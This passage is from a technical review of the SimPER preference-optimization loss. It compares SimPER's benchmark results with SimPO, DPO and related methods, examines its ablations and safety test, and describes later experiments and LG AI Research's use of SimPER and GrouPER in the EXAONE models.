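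The table contains at least one copying error. In the Mistral instruct setup, it lists SimPO's scores on GSM8K, ARC, TruthfulQA and Winograd for DPO as well. Meng and colleagues report DPO scores of 40.33, 65.36, 66.71 and 76.80 on these tasks. Using those scores changes SimPER's average rank only from 1.5 to 1.6, but SimPER is no longer first on GSM8K.

### Keeping the math skills a model already has

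The methods differ far more on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, than on most other tasks. The paper highlights SimPER's lead of 19.48 points over SimPO on Llama-3 base. The SFT models' scores, which Meng and colleagues report, change how to interpret that lead. DPO's score for Mistral instruct in the table below also comes from them.

| Setup | SFT | DPO | CPO | SimPO | SimPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
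| Mistral base | 28.13 | 21.76 | 33.06 | 22.21 | 33.02 |
| Mistral instruct | 40.49 | 40.33 | 38.74 | 35.25 | 40.11 |
| Llama-3 base | 46.32 | 38.67 | 46.93 | 31.54 | 51.02 |
| Llama-3 instruct | 68.69 | 49.81 | 67.40 | 50.72 | 68.61 |

SimPO lowered every model's math score. SimPER raised the two base models' scores by almost 5 points and left the instruct models' scores unchanged. Most of its lead therefore comes from avoiding SimPO's drop in scores, and the rest from improving the base models.

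CPO and SLiC, which add a supervised term that raises the likelihood of chosen responses, also keep most of the math ability, and KTO and SLiC beat SimPER on Mistral base. ORPO, which also has a supervised term, beats SimPER there too, with a score of 42.15, though that result comes from Meng and colleagues because Xiao and colleagues didn't include ORPO. But these methods do much worse on AlpacaEval 2. When Meng and colleagues added a supervised term to SimPO on the relabeled Llama-3 data, GSM8K rose from 55.65 to 64.06, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. SimPER is the only method in the comparison that combines high win rates with intact math scores, which is the best empirical argument for it.

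Xiao and colleagues suggest that SimPER works because it reduces the likelihood of chosen responses less, and in math these are usually the correct solutions. They tracked this likelihood during training on both base models, for SimPER and for SimPO with γ set to 0.3, 0.5, 1.2 and 1.6. It fell in every run, but least under SimPER, which also produced the widest gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected responses. The curves are consistent with the gradient argument for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. However, the plot for Llama-3 base omits γ = 1.0, the best setting for SimPO on that model.

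It is harder to tell whether the smaller decline causes the better math scores, because SimPER and SimPO differ in several ways. Adding a supervised term changed only the pressure on chosen responses, and math scores improved, which makes the explanation more plausible. Meng and colleagues also mention other possible causes of SimPO's poor math scores, such as the training data or a mismatch between the training and test prompt formats.

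### SimPO's sensitivity to γ

The case for removing hyperparameters depends on how much they affect performance. The paper opens with a figure in which SimPO's MT-Bench score varies with γ and the best value differs between models. This is weak evidence, because Xiao and colleagues later say that MT-Bench separates methods poorly.

Meng and colleagues provide better evidence on AlpacaEval 2. Setting γ to zero lowered SimPO's length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% on Mistral base, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% on Mistral instruct. A poor choice of γ can thus lower the win rate by more than the difference between SimPO and SimPER on one model and by very little on another.

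The comparison with tuned baselines may therefore understate SimPER's practical advantage. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues note that grid searches can be impractical for general practitioners, and they study how robust methods are to changes in hyperparameters. A similar test of SimPER would show its scores at all four learning rates. Xiao and colleagues publish only the best result for each setup, so it is unknown how much a poor learning rate would lower the scores.

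### Perplexity and response length

On held-out data, the most common perplexity was lower with SimPER than with SimPO, by about 1 on Mistral base and about 2 on Llama-3 base. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that SimPER's responses are more predictable and coherent. But SimPER trains on perplexity directly, so the lower value mainly shows that the training carries over to new data, and a model can assign low perplexity to a text without writing coherently itself.

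The SimPER paper also reports the correlation between response length and log-probability, as a check that SimPER doesn't reward long answers. The correlation was similar to SimPO's and clearly lower than DPO's. Meng and colleagues, who introduced this check for SimPO, caution that the correlation doesn't fully reflect how long a model's answers are. In their Mistral base experiments, DPO had the higher correlation, but SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about 26% longer than DPO's.

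Xiao and colleagues don't report average answer lengths, but the win rates offer some indirect evidence about the effect of length. In three of the four setups, SimPER's gain over SimPO is larger after correcting for length, which suggests that longer answers don't explain the gain. The exception is Llama-3 instruct, where the raw gain is 5.2 points and the length-controlled gain is 3.8.

### The two ablations

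An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to measure its effect. Xiao and colleagues tested two variants of SimPER on both base models, one without length normalization and one with a reference model. The table shows four of their ten tasks, chosen because Meng and colleagues also evaluated the SFT models on them.

| Model | Version | GSM8K | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winograd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
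| Mistral base | SFT only | 28.13 | 58.28 | 40.35 | 76.40 |
| | No length normalization | 28.73 | 59.81 | 40.57 | 77.03 |
| | With reference model | 26.91 | 61.86 | 43.62 | 76.72 |
| | SimPER | 31.92 | 63.50 | 53.64 | 76.25 |
| Llama-3 base | SFT only | 46.32 | 60.15 | 45.33 | 75.77 |
| | No length normalization | 44.28 | 60.58 | 46.87 | 76.64 |
| | With reference model | 45.19 | 63.40 | 50.84 | 75.77 |
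| | SimPER | 51.02 | 67.06 | 62.59 | 76.24 |

(The paper gives SimPER's GSM8K score on Mistral base as 31.92 here and 33.02 in its main comparison, without an explanation. Its rank is the same either way.)

When SimPER is trained without length normalization, all eight scores are within about 2 points of the SFT model's. The simplest explanation is that the model barely trained, as one would expect if gradients vanish for long responses. SimPO without length normalization still improved on the SFT model on Mistral base, with a length-controlled win rate of 11.9%, compared with 8.4% for SFT and 21.5% for normal SimPO. A lack of training is a harder explanation to apply to SimPER's IFEval score on Mistral, which was 1.66 without normalization and 15.83 with it, though there is no SFT score for comparison.

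Adding a reference model to SimPER lowered TruthfulQA scores by 10 points on Mistral and almost 12 on Llama-3, and it lowered GSM8K scores on both. A few other scores rose slightly, such as BBH on Llama-3, from 48.62 to 49.30. These results show that SimPER doesn't need a reference model to perform well. They are weaker evidence that a reference model does harm, because the paper doesn't give the formula for this version or indicate that it was tuned separately. On ARC and TruthfulQA, the version with a reference model scores between the SFT model and SimPER, which could mean that it needed a higher learning rate.

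A third ablation, SimPER without the rejected term, would have been useful. The paper's theorem about total variation distance uses only the chosen term, so this ablation would have shown how much of the method's performance the theorem could explain.

### What the safety test measured

For the safety experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH and had GPT-4 compare its responses with the chosen responses in the test set. SimPER won about 60% of the time, more than DPO, IPO or SimPO. They conclude from this that SimPER can ensure that responses are "not only high-quality but also safe and harmless".

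The test can't support that conclusion. GPT-4 had to choose which response was "more helpful and harmless" and give one answer for both qualities, under the label "More helpful". A response can therefore win by being much more useful and slightly more dangerous. The chosen response in the dataset is also only the better of two, so beating it doesn't make a response safe. A safety test would count harmful answers separately, for example by giving the model dangerous requests and recording how often it complies. The 60% does show that GPT-4 usually preferred SimPER's responses overall, on a fifth model and a different dataset.

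## Later experiments and use in the EXAONE models

Oh and colleagues at Seoul National University tested a method closely related to SimPER on math and programming problems. It scored about as well as DPO, but its accuracy collapsed in long training runs. LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the Korean company LG, has used SimPER and GrouPER, its own extension of SimPER, to train several EXAONE language models. This shows that the loss can be used in large training pipelines, but the models' benchmark scores don't isolate its contribution.

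### A comparison with DPO on math and code

Oh and colleagues studied Off-RL, which is the same as SimPER when the responses come in pairs. For their main dataset, which isn't paired, a model wrote eight solutions to each of about 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, and a script checked the final answers. The researchers discarded problems whose eight solutions were all correct or all incorrect. A problem with one correct solution and seven incorrect ones contributes one upward term and seven downward terms, whereas SimPER always has one of each.

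The table shows average accuracy in percent on seven math benchmarks, ranging from grade-school word problems to competition questions. SFT uses only the correct solutions. FPA (Future Policy Approximation) is the researchers' own modification of Off-RL.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | Off-RL | FPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.75 | 40.79 | 47.85 | 46.26 | 51.77 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.56 | 45.73 | 45.58 | 47.38 | 49.39 |
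| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.63 | 28.96 | 29.66 | 29.67 | 30.86 |

DPO performs better than Off-RL on one Qwen model and worse on the other, and neither method improves Llama noticeably. The two methods also score similarly on three programming benchmarks. On Qwen3-4B-Base, Off-RL averages 40.79 and DPO 40.32, while on Llama, Off-RL averages 26.02 and DPO 26.11.

Off-RL beats SFT on all three models, which suggests that incorrect solutions are useful training data. This is indirect evidence about SimPER's rejected term, which Xiao and colleagues never ablated. The comparison is confounded, because SFT also differs from Off-RL in using a logarithmic loss and a higher learning rate.

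In a smaller experiment that comes closer to SimPER itself, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Math-Step-DPO-10K, a dataset whose preference pairs compare individual reasoning steps instead of whole solutions. Across seven benchmarks, Off-RL averaged 44.84 and DPO 44.22. Off-RL's lead comes entirely from GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, where it scored 85.13 and DPO scored 77.94. On the other six benchmarks, DPO's average is slightly higher, at 38.6 against 38.1. Xiao and colleagues also found large gains over DPO on GSM8K in three of their four setups. SimPER's advantage in math may therefore be limited to easier problems.

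### Collapse in long training runs

Accuracy dropped abruptly during Off-RL training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When Oh and colleagues analyzed prolonged training, they found a clear drop in accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, at around 14,000 steps. The scores in the table don't reflect such collapses because the researchers used a validation set to decide when to stop training.

They attribute the collapse to gradient entanglement, arguing that Off-RL reduces the weight on incorrect solutions too late to protect the steps they share with correct ones. The measurements fit this account. The log-probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions fell together, and the number of incorrect solutions with a weight below 0.2 rose sharply only after accuracy began to fall.

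The problem seems worse in math than in chat. In a pilot experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the updates from preferred and rejected responses opposed each other much more strongly on MATH than on Anthropic-HH conversations or movie reviews.

The collapse doesn't mean that an ordinary SimPER run would fail. If each step used 64 responses, as in the main experiments, 14,000 steps amount to roughly ten or more passes through the data, whereas Xiao and colleagues trained for one. Oh and colleagues also used a learning rate of 3e-6 for Llama, three times the highest value that Xiao and colleagues tried. Llama solved only 43% of MATH500 before training, so its dataset may have contained more incorrect solutions than correct ones, an imbalance that SimPER's paired data rules out.

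Two simple attempted fixes lowered the average score on Qwen3-4B-Base. Halving the penalty on incorrect solutions reduced it from 46.26 to 45.09, which gives some support to SimPER's equal weighting of its two terms. A schedule that cut the learning rate to 80% of the original reduced it to 42.73. This is a large drop for a small change, so the learning rate still needs careful tuning.

### Bringing back a reference model

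FPA predicts where training is heading and reduces the weight on incorrect solutions earlier. It compares the current policy with a frozen reference model and extends the change between them. For each possible next token, the predicted probability is

$$\hat{\pi}(\text{token}) \propto \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token})^{1+\lambda}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})^{\lambda}}$$

where the constant λ sets how far ahead to predict. FPA then uses the geometric mean of these predicted probabilities as the response's weight in the update. With λ = 0, it is the same as Off-RL.

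Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and training has lowered the probability of one of them from 0.5 to 0.4. With λ = 2, the predicted probability is 0.4³/(0.4³ + 0.6³), or about 0.23. If this token belongs to an incorrect solution, FPA treats it as much less likely than it currently is. FPA has no effect at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical.

The prediction was accurate when the researchers tested it. The KL divergence between the policy after 5,000 steps and the actual policy after 20,000 was 12.69, and extrapolating the earlier policy with λ = 2 reduced it to 0.67.

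FPA thus restores the two things that SimPER removed, a reference model and a constant. It beat Off-RL at all five values of λ the researchers tried, from 0.5 to 10. Training was only about 3% slower than with Off-RL, and peak memory rose from 96 to 105 gigabytes. But storing the reference model's outputs in advance takes far more space than with DPO, because FPA needs a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

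Oh and colleagues also tried a more conventional use of the reference model, a KL penalty for drifting away from it. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the penalty raised Off-RL's average from 46.26 to 48.41. Scores improved on six of the seven benchmarks but fell by 10 points on GSM8K. The penalty depends on the policy only through the log-probability the policy assigns to responses that the reference model wrote. It therefore works much like SFT on the model's own earlier answers, both correct and incorrect, which directly counteracts the joint decline in probability.

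These results differ from those of the ablation by Xiao and colleagues, in which adding a reference model to SimPER lowered most scores. The two experiments used different data and probably different formulas, so both findings could be right. A reference model also doesn't guarantee stability. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier report of a similar collapse with DPO. They also point out that when one response in each pair is definitely correct and the other wrong, DPO's ideal solution gives the wrong response zero probability, however large β is.

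### How LG used SimPER in EXAONE Deep and EXAONE 4.0

LG AI Research used SimPER to train EXAONE Deep, a family of reasoning models from March 2025, on about 20,000 instances of preference data. The training also included supervised fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning.

EXAONE 4.0 followed in July 2025, in versions with 32 billion and 1.2 billion parameters. It can answer quickly or reason at length first. Its reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program or another model could check. According to *EXAONE 4.0* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the model became worse at other tasks as it specialized in reasoning, so the developers added a preference stage after reinforcement learning.

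After the model's reinforcement learning, the developers built the pairs by having it write 4 to 16 responses to each query. They then labeled one response as chosen and another as rejected, using a mix of scores that varied by task. Training on the model's own responses suits SimPER, which gives little weight to chosen responses to which the model assigns low probability.

The preference training had two stages. The first aimed to shorten the model's reasoning without making it less accurate, so on reasoning problems with checkable answers, the chosen response was the shortest correct one. The second used scores for human preference and for staying in one language. In reasoning mode, the preference labels depended only on the final answer, not the reasoning. The developers reused some first-stage data in the second stage to keep training stable.

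SimPER's loss averages over tokens, so it doesn't favor short answers, and the preference for brevity comes from the choice of pairs. However, length does affect how SimPER treats text that both responses share. Suppose a chosen response has 1,000 tokens, a rejected one has 2,000, and both have an inverse perplexity of 0.6. Each shared token gets an upward push of 0.6/1,000 and a downward push of 0.6/2,000, for a net upward push. If the rejected responses tended to be longer, LG's selection rule would have partly protected against the problem that Oh and colleagues describe.

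### GrouPER: from pairs to groups

Choosing one pair from as many as 16 responses leaves most of them unused. *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) introduces GrouPER, or "Group-wise SimPER", which trains on a whole group of responses instead. LG AI Research developed GrouPER for K-EXAONE, a model from January 2026 with 236 billion parameters, about 23 billion of which are active for each token.

For each prompt, the model writes G responses before the preference stage begins. Each response gets a reward $r_i$ that combines rule-based checks with scores from a model that grades several qualities against a rubric. GrouPER converts the rewards into weights between −1 and 1:

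$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}, \qquad A_i = 2\,\frac{z_i - \min(z)}{\max(z) - \min(z)} - 1$$

The loss replaces SimPER's fixed +1 and −1 with these weights:

$$L_{\text{GrouPER}} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, p_\theta(y_i)$$

where $p_\theta(y_i)$ is again the inverse perplexity.

For example, four responses with rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 5 have a mean reward of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the standardized rewards are −1, −1/3, −1/3 and 5/3. Rescaling them gives weights of −1, −0.5, −0.5 and 1. If the inverse perplexities are 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, the weighted sum is −0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.7 = −0.3, and the loss is 0.3/4 = 0.075.

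The standardizing step has no effect on the result. Subtracting the mean shifts every reward equally, so it disappears from the differences in the second formula, and the standard deviation cancels between the numerator and denominator. The weights are simply

$$A_i = 2\,\frac{r_i - \min(r)}{\max(r) - \min(r)} - 1$$

With two responses, GrouPER always gives the better one a weight of 1 and the worse one a weight of −1. The loss is then $-\frac{1}{2}(p_w - p_l)$, which is half the SimPER loss. In larger groups without ties for first or last place, GrouPER applies SimPER to the best and worst responses and adds the others with weights between −1 and 1.

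Because of the rescaling, a response gets a positive weight only if its reward is above the midpoint between the lowest and highest rewards, which may differ from the average. With rewards of 1, 1, 2.5 and 5, the third response's reward is above the average of 2.375, but its weight is −0.25. The weights needn't sum to zero. In the worked example they sum to −1, so if all four responses had the same length and inverse perplexity, training would lower the probability of any opening they shared.

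LG AI Research argues in *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology*, a plain-language introduction to K-EXAONE, that scoring responses in groups stabilizes learning because the noise in individual samples cancels out. Averaging over more responses can have this effect, but the lowest and highest rewards set the scale for the whole group, so one badly scored response can change every weight. The formula also doesn't reflect how far apart the rewards are. Two responses with rewards of 4.9 and 5.0 get weights of −1 and 1, just as they would with rewards of 1 and 5, even if the difference of 0.1 is only noise. If all the rewards are equal, the formula divides by zero, so the developer has to skip the group or set its weights another way.

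The formula also connects GrouPER to the experiments by Oh and colleagues. If correct responses get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0, GrouPER's weights are exactly +1 and −1. For groups of eight, this is the Off-RL objective that Oh and colleagues trained on after discarding groups whose responses all had the same reward. Neither group of researchers points this out, but the main Off-RL results, including the collapse, therefore apply directly to GrouPER with correctness rewards. LG, however, used GrouPER with graded rewards and mostly for other purposes, such as chat, safety and creative writing, where responses may share less text.

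### DPO for images, GrouPER for text

In April 2026, LG AI Research released EXAONE 4.5, which adds a 1.2-billion-parameter image encoder to the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 design. *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes several rounds of preference training, some before reinforcement learning and some at the end. The developers used GrouPER with groups of four for text because it makes better use of data with several rejected responses per prompt. They used DPO with β = 0.1 for vision tasks because it "provides stable optimization through a reference model".

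This choice suggests that LG's developers considered the lack of a reference model a possible weakness, at least for images. But the description of this training stage gives no measurements of stability, so it is evidence only of the developers' judgment. In reinforcement learning, they penalized drift from a reference model for EXAONE 4.0 to preserve what the model had learned in SFT, but dropped the penalty for K-EXAONE to improve performance and save computation.

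K-EXAONE 2.0 is a 750-billion-parameter model from summer 2026. Its model card, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, and the abstract of *K-EXAONE 2.0 Technical Report* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) mention post-training but don't name a preference objective, so neither is evidence that LG kept using GrouPER.

### What LG's adoption can show

LG AI Research used SimPER or GrouPER in four releases over about a year, in models ranging from 1.2 billion to 236 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues had tested no model larger than 8 billion. The releases show that this kind of loss can work at a much larger scale and in a more complicated training process, including after reinforcement learning. The developers presumably found the results good enough to keep using it. Because all four releases come from one company, they are not independent endorsements of the method.

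A developer may also choose SimPER because it reduces memory use and tuning, and these savings grow with the size of the model. A frozen copy of K-EXAONE, which SimPER does not need, would take up about 472 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

The K-EXAONE report states that GrouPER improves performance on general tasks. The main benchmark results can't confirm this because they compare complete models. K-EXAONE differs from EXAONE 4.0 in size, architecture, tokenizer, training data and preference loss. K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 72.6 on IFBench, an instruction-following test, compared with 67.3 for K-EXAONE, but it is also more than three times as large. Even within EXAONE 4.0, an improvement from the preference stage could come from how the developers selected the preference pairs rather than from SimPER.

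A developer could isolate the effect of the loss by training copies of one model, taken after reinforcement learning, on the same responses with GrouPER, SimPER and DPO, tuning the learning rate for each. Comparing GrouPER with SimPER would show whether the extra responses help, and comparing SimPER with DPO would show whether dropping the reference model hurts performance at this scale.
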